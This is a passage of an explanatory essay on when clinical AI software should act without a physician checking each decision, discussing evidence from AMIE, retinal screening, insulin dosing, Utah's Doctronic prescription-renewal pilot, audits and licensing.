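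They prefer a study of Google's AMIE, in which specialists approved of how the software drew out the main complaint in 97% of simulated consultations, compared with 50% for physicians. But AMIE's patients were actors, who were also describing somebody else's illness. Actors who have studied a case may also report it more clearly than a frightened patient would.

Their strongest evidence comes from 461 real visits to a virtual clinic. The software questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, and a physician who could see the recommendations then made her own. Reviewers rated the software's recommendations higher. Because the software questioned the patients itself, this answers the objection that AI works only on facts a person has prepared. It is weaker evidence that physicians make good advice worse, because the physicians may not have read the software's recommendations.

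Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* raises other doubts about what appears to be the same study. The patients' complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the reviewers were not blinded. The software also gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, which is a sensible safeguard but left clinicians to treat those patients without its help.

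### Better decisions and healthier patients

Even in real clinics, a more accurate decision may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* draws this lesson from decades of efforts to improve hospital quality. Hospitals often got better at things that were easy to measure, such as following a guideline, without any benefit to patients. Ranji mentions the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which improved clinicians' records but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

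Ranji is right that accuracy is a substitute measure, and researchers rely on it heavily. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged success by short-term tasks rather than by patient outcomes. But the objection applies equally to clinician review, because no large trial has shown that having a physician approve each output of an accurate algorithm helps patients live longer. The Kenyan trial cannot settle the dispute either, since no patient in it received care from the software alone.

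Emanuel says that researchers cannot easily run the missing trials because nobody has settled who would regulate the software, pay for it or be liable for it. These open questions hinder trials of outcomes, but they don't prevent a hospital from measuring the accuracy condition. The hospital can record the software's output before the clinician sees it, record her final decision, and use later tests and follow-up to establish which was correct. It can then calculate a, c and w for its own patients while a clinician still decides every case.

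### Rare but grave errors

Software that is right more often than a doctor could still occasionally make a mistake that no doctor would, and testing will not easily rule this out. If a company tries its software on 500 cases and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000 (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a network of clinics handling 100,000 cases a year would see about 600 dangerous errors. The *JAMA* article notes that language models behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, in which researchers try to provoke failures, and that physicians still matched or beat AI in some cases with atypical features.

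Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that doctors make grave mistakes too, and cite an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They are right to insist on comparing algorithms with doctors. But a doctor's blind spot affects only her own patients, while a flaw in a widely used model affects every clinic that runs it until somebody notices. The correction can also reach every clinic at once, if someone is looking for the flaw.

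Clinicians are most likely to catch absurd errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a pregnancy diagnosis in an elderly man, because rejecting them takes no careful reasoning. The danger of rare blunders is therefore a reason to check outputs that would be disastrous if wrong, but not to ask a clinician to reconsider every ordinary diagnosis. In such a narrow check, c could be high and w close to zero. A programmer can write some of these checks as fixed limits, such as a maximum dose.

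### Decisions that depend on values

In the same week as the *JAMA* essay, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for the physician's role. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five responsibilities: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgment, helping to design care that uses the technology, making sure it is safe and fair in use, and preparing the next generation of doctors. According to the framework, physicians will give up some of today's tasks, but their responsibilities will remain "remarkably stable".

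In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says that physicians have to be in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. The second statement weakens the first, because if reading a test is only a part of medicine, software could do that part alone while physicians did the rest.

Wachter compares the physician to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover that he also greeted guests, called taxis and kept an eye on strangers. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate physician in the loop could kill someone.

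Both can be right, because diagnosing a patient and helping him decide on treatment are separate jobs. The 78-year-old man with emphysema needs someone to explain what a 14% chance of cancer means and to find out how he feels about a biopsy. The physician can do that without recalculating the 14%. As Parsons and Rodman argue, someone should be responsible for the decision to treat, but that is a reason to involve a clinician after the diagnosis, not to have her correct it. The jobs are harder to separate when the conversation produces new evidence. If the man mentions that an old scan showed the same nodule, the physician has information the software lacked, and she needs the authority to act on it.

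### Retinal screening and insulin doses

A few systems already act without a clinician approving each case. The oldest is LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in primary care. In the trial that supported that decision, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 91% of the others.

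The screening software misses about one in eight cases of the eye disease it checks for, but there are good reasons to let it work alone. It answers one narrow question. An eye specialist examines the patients it flags, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, not an operation. Patients it clears should be tested again in a year, and the disease usually progresses slowly. Most importantly, many patients would otherwise not be screened at all. If 100 people at a clinic have the disease and only half would otherwise see a specialist, the software finds 87 of them instead of at most 50. Requiring a specialist to confirm every clear result would bring back the shortage that led the clinic to buy the software.

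UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the target and the limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The clinician oversees the rules once instead of approving each dose. Acting quickly can have a large benefit. In a 2023 randomized trial of a voice-based insulin program, patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days when physicians adjusted it. But the trial was small, and adjusting the dose of a known drug to measured blood sugar is much easier to automate than diagnosing an illness.

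### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic has attracted more attention than either product, although its software does not yet act alone. The patient answers questions online, and the software decides whether to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs but may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not allow AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

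*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would act alone. Three months later, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and complained that the board had heard about the agreement only after it was made.

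The state refused. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), says that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. In the second phase, a clinician will review prescriptions soon after the software issues them, and in the third, clinicians will check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. The program was still in its first phase in August.

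The results of the first five months are easier to follow for 1,000 requests:

| Software's decision | Requests | What physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | The first reviewer agreed in about 655 cases and wanted more information in 65 |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | Agreed in about 193 cases and found the software too cautious in 87 |

A second physician reviewed the 65 doubtful renewals. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the 720 cases, which leaves about 22 that neither would have approved on the information available.

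These figures show broad agreement but do not establish that the software is safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians relied on information the software had gathered, so their review would not catch a side effect it had failed to ask about. Counting a renewal as appropriate when either physician approves can also only raise the percentage. Agreement would also be high if physicians rarely noticed the software's errors. Doctronic could test this before it leaves the first phase by deliberately inserting errors for the physicians to find.

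In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it planned to measure most outcomes later. The pilot has so far tested the software with a physician in the loop, and therefore provides little evidence about what will happen when the physician is no longer involved.

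### What could replace the clinician's check

Law professor W. Nicholson Price II thinks oversight relies too much on individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants the FDA to require evidence of how software performs with minimal oversight, so that it can work safely in places with little medical expertise. Experts would check random samples once the software was in use. As long as clinicians stay in the loop, he would give them clear and limited tasks.

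Requiring diagnostic software to be safe without expert review is a sound principle, because it prevents a developer from relying on a review that may be inattentive or never happen. However, some useful products would fail this test. A program that finds many extra cancers and raises many false alarms could be dangerous alone but valuable to a radiologist. Regulators could still approve such a product for use with a clinician if the developer had measured how well clinicians correct its errors.

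Random checks can easily miss rare errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them dangerously wrong, and a clinic reviews a random 10%. The sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten errors. If reviewers notice only 40% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to 66%. Audits should therefore concentrate on risky drugs and diagnoses, and on patients who come back or go to hospital soon afterwards. Because audits find errors after the software has acted, they protect later patients better than the patients whose cases are reviewed.

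*First, do NOHARM* tested another substitute, in which a second language model revises the first one's answer. The second model is inexpensive and doesn't fatigue, but it can share the first model's mistakes or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The condition with a, c and w applies to the second model as much as to a physician.

Licensing would add someone with the power to stop the software. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in 2026 that regulators license clinical AI, so the two sides of the *JAMA* dispute agree on at least part of the remedy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework. A license could limit software to certain conditions and patients, require a period of supervised work, and expire unless the developer showed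 good results. The FDA borrows some of these ideas for devices in its discussion paper.

The comparison with a doctor's license has a weakness, because a vendor can replace a model overnight after it passes its tests. Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor might make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A license would have to apply to a particular version and task, and require new tests after any important change. Mello also finds the Utah contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, although the company has malpractice insurance for the software. A licensing board could make such insurance a condition of the license.

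Suspending an AI model's license would be harder than suspending a doctor's, because thousands of patients could lose their care on the same day. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. They would need those doctors just as much if a regulator suspended a faulty model. Payment is also unsettled because, as epocrates notes, reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. A hospital that removes the clinician's check to save money will have little reason to fund the audits and standby doctors that replace it, unless insurers also pay for them.
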